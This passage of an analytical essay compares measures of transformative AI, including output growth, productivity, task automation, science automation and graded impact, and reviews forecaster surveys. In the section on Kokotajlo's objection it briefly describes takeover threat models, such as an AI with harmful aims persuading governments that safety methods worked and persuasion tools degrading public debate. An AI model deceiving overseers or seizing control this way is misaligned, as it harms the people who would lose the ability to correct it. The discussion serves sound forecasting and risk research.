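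The effect could also go the other way, if people came to prefer goods that machines can multiply quickly. Trammell thinks growth a million times faster than today's is entirely possible, but he gives roughly even odds that growth will never rise more than about tenfold. Those odds combine a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches or human company, keeps growth below that level and a further one-in-six chance that growth stays below it even with full automation. His median is therefore almost exactly at Cotra's threshold, although he thinks full automation will probably happen.

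### What no price index could show

A single total also leaves out effects that don't depend on how statisticians combine prices. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists growth as one of nine subjects for economists to study. Income distribution, decision-making power, safety risks and human well-being are separate items.

A dollar of output counts the same whoever receives it. *GAGI* (2026), which proposes an index adjusted for inequality, points out that a country can report record growth while the typical household's living standard stagnates or falls. What the total leaves out can differ greatly even between rich countries. According to Skeptic's *The Measure of the Wealth of Nations*, the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow found that consumption per person in France was 60% of the US level. After they allowed for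 France's longer lives, greater leisure and lower inequality, the figure rose to 92%.

Output figures reflect even less about who holds power. Two countries could have national accounts that were identical in every detail for fifty years, even if voters could remove the government in only one of them. The difference would affect output only if the government that voters could not remove spent money differently or managed the economy worse.

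Poor health lowers output when it keeps people from working, but output doesn't include most of the value people get from being healthy. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods available at the time would not have saved him. The OECD working paper *Multi‑dimensional Living Standards* finds that longer lives have improved welfare in OECD countries almost as much as higher incomes have.

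Economic output could rise even after every human had died. Statisticians count new machines and factories as final goods, so an economy in which automated factories built more automated factories would keep growing by the usual definition.

Finally, a growth rate describes one year and doesn't show whether people could reverse what happened in it. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and recovered the next year. If people had instead lost the ability to change their governments, output might not have fallen, and they might never have regained that ability.

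In principle, economists can put a price on unpriced things by asking people how much they would pay to gain them or accept to give them up. Trammell counts health and even freedom among the things that could be priced this way. The method works reasonably well for small changes in the lives of people who can answer honestly. People under a government that punishes complaints cannot answer honestly, and nobody can ask people who will be born after a change has become permanent.

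### Four test cases

The cases below involve four kinds of change, each of which could plausibly matter as much as the industrial revolution. "Potential growth" means the growth there would be if people used the AI wherever that was profitable, as in Cotra's definition.

| Case | Does output grow by 30% a year? | Is potential growth at least 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| A free cure for most disease | No | No, unless the AI can do much else |
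| A permanent surveillance state, with 3% growth | No | No, if the AI is good only at surveillance |
| 30% growth with flat incomes for most people | Yes | Yes, if AI is the cause |
| Strong AI that only armies use | No | Yes, if it could also do civilian work |

Suppose health care takes a tenth of all spending, and a free cure makes four-fifths of it unnecessary. Output at first falls by 8%, because hospitals treat fewer people. Once the former nurses and pharmacists find equally productive work elsewhere, output returns to its original level. People are now healthier and have about 9% more of everything other than health care, but statisticians record no growth. If healthier people also worked 10% more hours, output would rise by about 10%, or a little more than three years of ordinary growth.

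A cure's price affects measured growth more than its medical benefit does. If a cure took a tenth of all spending while the number of people receiving it doubled in a year, it would add ten percentage points to that year's growth. One of Wentworth's readers described a pill that gives people thirty more healthy years. The pill would raise output considerably if its price started high and fell gradually, but it might even reduce output if it sold for almost nothing from the first day, because it would put much of the health-care industry out of business. The reader concluded that output is a fair measure of progress only when new technologies arrive gradually.

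An AI that could cure most disease might be just as good at other kinds of research. It would then meet Cotra's definition because of its discoveries in those other fields rather than its cures.

A permanent surveillance state would fit the third of Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI, yet a forecaster who looked only at output would see nothing unusual. Even slower growth would not help the forecaster much. If the regime reduced growth from 3% to 2%, the world would be less than half as rich after a century as it would otherwise have been. But 2% is well within the normal range for a single year, and the forecaster would reasonably blame an ageing population or a trade war.

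World output can grow while most people's incomes stay flat. Total income equals total output, so the gains must then go to a minority or stay inside companies. Suppose the richest 1% begin with 20% of all income, everyone else's income stays the same, and output grows by 30% a year. After ten years the richest 1% receive 94% of all income and earn 65 times as much as before.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the term "ghost GDP" for growth in output that exceeds growth in workers' incomes. It also describes how AI could offset this by making goods cheaper, so that the same wages buy more. Real incomes would then stay flat only if companies kept most of the savings as profit, or if people spent most of their money on things AI had not made cheaper, such as housing.

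Growth could continue even if most households bought no more than before, because the machines that companies buy with their profits also count as final goods. A forecaster who judges by growth alone would be right to call this economy transformed, but would say the same of a world in which everyone became fourteen times as rich.

**Strong AI in military use.** Kokotajlo describes a cold war in which the great powers keep most of their best AI research off the market, so growth does not accelerate even though it could. Official figures would show little of this. Statisticians usually value defence at cost, as they do other public services, so an army that became ten times as powerful on the same budget would not raise measured output. If world military spending were 2.5% of output and doubled in a year, the increase would add at most 2.5 percentage points to that year's growth.

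Such AI could still meet Cotra's definition, but outsiders would have to learn what a secret system could do before they could apply it.

### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that growth is only loosely connected to the point of no return. He expects that point to be a period in which people gradually lose influence over the future, rather than a single day.

Kokotajlo's argument rests on two separate delays. AI with one set of abilities can speed up the economy, but only after firms have designed products, built factories and displaced established competitors. AI that can give someone lasting control needs different abilities and has its own delay. Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in 2032 and takes eight years to raise growth noticeably, while AI that can win political struggles arrives in 2036 and takes one year to do so. The point of no return then comes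 in 2037 and growth rises in 2040, even though the economically useful AI came first. Other dates would reverse the order. He therefore thinks that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why the abilities and the delays should match.

AI might bring about the point of no return without producing more goods and services. An AI with harmful aims could do so without military force if it persuaded governments that its developer's safety methods had worked. Many respected people would probably be saying so already, and the AI would only have to support them. Kokotajlo also considers persuasion tools that damage public debate so badly that people can no longer work out what to do about AI.

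His historical example is European conquest, most of which came before world growth picked up. Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. Europeans started with limited advantages and built on them, and by 1700 they dominated many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia that they did not formally rule.

National figures make the example less clear. By Maddison's estimates, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, so one of the conquering economies was already speeding up. The rate in Spain rose only from 0.11% to 0.13%, although Spain built a far larger American empire during those two centuries. Britain's figures might have given an observer some warning, but Spain's would have given almost none.

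Kokotajlo makes a related complaint about Christiano's use of output doublings to describe AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. Kokotajlo would rather ask how far the years before the point of no return have five features:

- **Warning shots:** smaller failures happen first, and people can learn from them.
- **Heterogeneity:** the most important AI systems differ from one another and are not all copies of one model.
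- **Risk awareness:** many more people are seriously worried about AI.
- **Multipolarity:** many groups make progress in AI, not just a few projects.
- **Craziness:** important changes come so quickly that the world no longer resembles the one people planned for.

A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that AI gains no transformative ability that most influential people had thought very unlikely to arrive within the next year.

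These features matter because they affect how well people could respond. None of them is a quantity of goods, and Kokotajlo gives an example in which they suggest a fast takeoff while output suggests a slow one. A government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds an AI with human-level abilities that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to replace ordinary workers but clever enough to remove its opponents. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's measure, because output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, even though the people affected lose control almost immediately.

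Nobody knows whether growth would accelerate before or after the point of no return. Kokotajlo reported in a later review of his essay that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because companies could develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier inventions. Another reader, Matthew Barnett, added the J-curve, the early dip that can follow a major new technology, as a reason to expect growth to come late. Kokotajlo guesses that AI would have to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks to raise growth, and that those tasks might well include enough to cause a loss of control.

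### In defence of a single number

One reply to these objections is that a forecasting target does not have to measure what is good. Simon Kuznets, who led the design of the US national accounts, warned in 1934 against treating growth as a measure of well-being, and economists have used the figures for other purposes ever since. A forecast of 30% growth with flat incomes can be useful even if the outcome would be bad. How useful a target is depends on the decision it informs. Output is close to what someone planning power stations or pensions needs to forecast, but it is less useful to a grantmaker trying to reduce the risks of AI, who could spend decades preparing for a boom and overlook the risk of losing control of AI.

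Another reply is that very large effects usually show up in output somehow. The Cato Institute, a free-market US think tank, argues that output mirrors many of the non-monetary things people care about. Trammell agrees up to a point. At any given time, people usually live better in countries with higher output, and within a country, life is usually better in the years and centuries when output is higher. But he argues that these patterns are little help in judging which of several possible futures would be best. In his string-quartet example, richer countries would still be better places to live and each generation would still be better off than the last, yet the future with slower growth would be better.

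*Explosive growth from AI automation* treats the figures as more reliable. It argues that measurement errors are unlikely to be large and systematic enough to hide explosive growth, though it recommends a wider range of forecasts to allow for them. This is convincing when AI multiplies most of what people already buy, but less so when spending moves to new goods, because statisticians could then report modest growth without making any error. Of the four test cases, only the economy with flat incomes would reliably reach the threshold, and it is the only one in which people produce much more to sell.

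The best practical argument for a single total is that it lets two forecasters see how much their forecasts differ. Muehlhauser's six measures would reveal more about the cure and the surveillance state, but they include no rule for weighing longer lives against lost elections. A single total weighs outcomes by their prices. A luxury yacht counts for as much as all the vaccines the same money could buy, and a vote counts for nothing. Someone who adopts the growth criterion accepts those weights, perhaps without having thought about them.

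The criterion is therefore neutral between kinds of AI but not between kinds of impact. A forecaster who uses it can count one general model or fifty narrow ones, and a boom in research or a boom in digital workers, because all of them raise production. The same forecaster has to leave out a cure that people give away or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Suppose there is a 30% chance this century of AI that raises growth tenfold and, independently, a 15% chance of AI that changes the world as much without doing so. The chance of at least one is

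1 − 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 40%

but the growth forecast is 30%. Karnofsky did not want to tie transformative AI to one kind of system, because the transition might come from another. The same reasoning counts against tying it to one kind of effect.

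## Other measures and what each gives up

Researchers have also measured AI's effect by productivity, by the share of work that AI could do, by whether AI can do science, by grades of social change, and by several indicators together. Four questions help to compare these measures with output growth:

1. Does the measure leave the kind of AI open?
2. Does it have a long historical record?
3. Can observers check whether AI has met it?
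4. How much of the change does it cover?

### Productivity growth

Brynjolfsson and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes this definition on his blog, along with three ways this might happen. AI could make radically new products and production processes possible, make mental work abundant compared with other inputs, or create new kinds of economic organisation. Like the growth criterion, the definition therefore does not specify the kind of AI.

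TFP excludes growth that comes only from adding machines or workers. If an excavation firm buys a second set of excavators and hires a second crew, it digs twice as much but its TFP stays the same.

If TFP usually grows by 1.2% a year, as in the earlier examples, the threshold is 3.6–6%. If capital grows as fast as output and the workforce grows by 1%, output has to grow by 7–11% a year, far less than Cotra requires. The threshold is still high by historical standards. Chad Syverson, an economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026), estimates that past technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the computer, raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. That increase would take TFP growth from 1.2% to at most 2.7%.

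The TFP definition does better than the growth criterion if people use AI to work less. Suppose TFP grows by 6% a year and everyone cuts their hours by 8% a year. A 40-hour week shrinks to about 17 hours within a decade, but output grows by only 6 ÷ 0.6 − 8 = 2% a year, which is not unusual.

TFP growth is a worse measure when AI speeds up growth by replacing workers on a huge scale. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, output growth could then rise towards the pace at which the world adds computing power, historically 20–30% a year. Suppose output and capital both grow by 30% a year, human hours stay the same, and machines earn 95% of all income. TFP growth is then 30 − 0.95 × 30 = 1.5%, well below the threshold, even though machines do almost all the work. With capital's old share of 40%, TFP growth would be 18%, above the threshold, as in the earlier example of digital workers.

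TFP is also harder to observe than output, especially while a technology is new. Syverson attributes the J-curve, the early dip and later rise in productivity, to measurement error. Retraining staff and redesigning work are investments, but statisticians usually count only their cost, so they understate productivity at first. Later, the redesigned firms produce more, and statisticians overstate productivity because they never counted the redesign as an input. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that with other technologies the understatement could last well over a decade and add up to more than 10%. An error of 10% over ten years is about one percentage point a year, nearly as much as TFP normally grows. The J-curve is therefore one of the best reasons to expect late confirmation of the definition, which Brynjolfsson also helped to write.

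Statisticians can calculate total factor productivity (TFP) only where they have figures for capital, hours and income shares, so TFP estimates do not go back to early farming. Because the calculation starts from output, TFP also misses effects that output does not capture, such as a free cure or a surveillance state.

### The share of tasks that AI could do

In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered timing how long growth would take to rise from 5% to 30%. That would have been easy to measure, but he worried that AI's abilities might improve explosively while bottlenecks kept output from responding. He instead estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.

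A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a worker's brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do from second to second, but not the physical effort. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from changing their software and working methods as needed, and could finish those changes within a year if they made it a priority. To automate the task, developers must also be able to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it.

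Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He valued the 20% at about $10 trillion a year, because world output was about $100 trillion and about half of it went to workers. His central guess was that AI would take three years to get from 20% to 100%. He gave a 10% chance that it would take less than four months and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years.

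Davidson's measure can detect full automation even when new goods hold down growth, as string quartets did in Trammell's example. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* describes a case in which machines take over all work but measured output grows by only 1.5% a year. AI in this economy would score 100% on Davidson's measure.

The task share is a worse measure for AI that only does research. If research made up 3% of the value of all cognitive work in 2020, AI that did all of it would score 3%, far below Davidson's starting point, even if its discoveries raised growth to 30%.

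The set of tasks also changes over time. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, point out that people have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks humans did in 1800. In the labour-only model with σ at 0.5, making 80% of tasks free raises output 25-fold, which is only about 1.4% growth a year over 225 years. Davidson avoids this problem by fixing the task weights at their 2020 values, but the longer the transition takes, the less those weights describe the work people do.

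He also acknowledged that the share would be hard to measure and that it does not specify what the AI costs to run. A task share alone is a poor guide to growth. For example, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies a task share of 19.9% by an average productivity gain of 175.1% and labour's 57% share of costs to forecast a 20% rise in productivity over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. That forecast assumes that the set of tasks stays the same.

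### AI that automates science

Karnofsky chose a milestone closer to the cause of faster growth. He calls it PASTA, meaning AI that can do all the work of advancing science and technology. Such AI could restart the ideas feedback loop, because the number of human minds would no longer limit innovation.

Karnofsky's milestone can come years before growth speeds up. Suppose AI takes over all research in 2032, but growth stays near 3% until 2045 because companies need time to test the discoveries and build factories. His measure would date transformative AI to 2032, while the growth criterion would date it to 2045. The earlier date is more useful to a grantmaker worried about weapons that such AI might invent, or about AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended.

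On the other hand, AI that could do most office and factory work but no original research might raise growth to 30% without meeting the PASTA milestone.

Karnofsky's definition also sets no minimum speed-up. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of design and analysis and six of waiting for trial results. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the drug would still take six years, so drugs would arrive only about 1.7 times as fast. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarises a chapter by Benjamin Jones, who also stresses such bottlenecks. He finds that AI able to do many research tasks matters more than AI that is superhuman at a few.

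Some forecasters use a narrower milestone, the automation of AI research. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). METR notes that some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* calls the conditions under which automated AI research would cause explosive growth "demanding".

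There is no historical precedent for automated research, though growth models suggest what might follow. It would also be difficult to check whether PASTA had arrived. If PASTA is a collection of systems, it may have no obvious arrival date, and outsiders would have to find out whether a laboratory still needed the human scientists it employed.

### Grades of transformation

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that people use "transformative" for everything from changes already under way in banking to a new industrial revolution. They propose three grades, which differ in how broad and extreme the change could be. All three require "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it.

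| Grade | Definition | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Any AI technology or application that could lead to practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain or sector, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Any AI technology or application that could lead to practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society; one key sign is a pervasive rise in economic productivity | Electricity and the internal combustion engine |
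| Radically transformative AI | AI that meets the definition of transformative AI and could also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse social trends that people had thought practically irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) grades AI's possible impact as narrowly transformative, transformative or radically transformative. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the top grade, radically transformative. The paper uses "transformative AI" for the middle grade, which is comparable to electricity, so someone who forecasts it in that sense is forecasting a change that might never bring growth near 30%.

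The grades capture the effects of the permanent surveillance state better than output does. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give widespread AI surveillance as an example of the narrow grade, but accept that it could have much wider effects if it made authoritarian rule robust. If it ended elections everywhere, it could reach the top grade by reversing a long social trend, even with output growing at 3%.

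Definitions that compare AI with past changes are less helpful when the size of the change is in dispute. Suppose AI raises growth from 3% to 6% for thirty years, leaving the world about 2.4 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. One observer could compare this with electricity and another with the industrial revolution, and the definitions give no number for deciding between them. This AI is not transformative by the growth criterion.

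Observers would also have to judge whether a change is irreversible before anyone has seriously tried to reverse it. Because the grades depend on what an AI could do, a system nobody ever used might still belong in the top grade. Forecasters can compare historical cases, but they have no continuous record of "transformativeness" to extend.

### Several indicators instead of one

Before they settled on a TFP threshold, Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed following seven groups of indicators:

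- resources used for AI, such as computing power, staff and energy
- the abilities of AI and robots, and how easily capital can replace labour
- productivity, output, wages and employment
- share prices, energy prices and interest rates
- new industries and rapid turnover among firms
- inequality and labour's share of income
- trade and income gaps between countries

They expected the indicators together to show what kind of change was happening and how fast. They did not expect any one indicator to have a sharp boundary marking the arrival of transformative AI.

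A list of measures that includes labour's share of income and interest rates can distinguish 30% growth that makes everyone richer from 30% growth that leaves most people's incomes flat, because labour's share would fall much further in the second case. It might also give earlier warning, since interest rates could rise before output does if investors expect AI to raise growth.

Like Muehlhauser's six measures, the seven groups of indicators have no rule for combining them into one verdict. In an investment bubble, share prices, energy use and spending on computing power could all soar, and many new firms could appear, even if AI never did much useful work. A forecaster who counted how many indicators had moved might wrongly conclude that AI had transformed the economy, a mistake they would avoid by looking at output.

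The list also rests on an assumption, because computing power and energy are good signs of progress only if advanced AI needs a lot of both. A much more efficient design could transform the economy while hardly changing either indicator.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Kind of AI left open? | Long historical record? | Can observers check it? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output | Yes | Yes, but very rough before 1500 | Yes, but late | Goods and services, at their prices |
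| TFP growth | Yes | For modern economies only | Partly, since it depends on how statisticians count inputs | Output growth that added inputs do not explain |
| Share of cognitive tasks | Any design that does mental work | No | Only by expert judgment | Ability to do paid mental work, even if nobody uses it |
| Automation of science | Any design that does research | No | Probably only from inside laboratories | Ability to do research, whatever comes of it |
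| Three grades | Yes | Separate cases, no continuous series | Only by judgment | Any practically irreversible change |
| Several indicators | Mostly | For some of them | Each one separately, but not the overall verdict | Whatever is on the list |

Output growth has the longest record and needs the least judgment. The measures of ability can show earlier how transformative AI is, and the grades and lists can include changes that have no price.

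### What forecasters and economists used in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, many economists defined advanced AI by its abilities and treated growth as an outcome to predict. For a conference in September 2025, Agrawal and colleagues asked economists to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, means millions of systems at least as capable as the brightest people in nearly every field of thought, each working 10 to 100 times as fast. A year later, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also defined transformative AI by ability. It compared policies at three stages: AI as a tool, full automation of some essential tasks, and full automation of all of them.

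Defining transformative AI by what it can do lets researchers ask how much it would raise growth. That question isn't useful if transformative AI is defined as AI that raises growth tenfold, because the definition already gives the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask it in its economic survey because it had described rapid AI progress in terms of capabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an occupational milestone for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The baseline is human performance in 2025, and the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The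 milestone counts as met when more than half the panel agrees that it has been, so the result is clear but depends on the panel's opinion.

Because of its cost limit, this milestone could be reached without much economic growth. A system that costs four times as much as a human professional could qualify, yet few firms would buy it to replace their staff. Conversely, AI that did nine-tenths of office work at a hundredth of the cost would not qualify if it could not master one occupation, even if it caused an enormous boom.

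The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does, the median date for that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the experts' two probabilities gives about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039.

The same panel rated AI's likely importance on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. This average is only roughly comparable with the AGI figures, which are medians, but it suggests that some experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture before it meets the occupational milestone, or before most of the panel agrees that it has.
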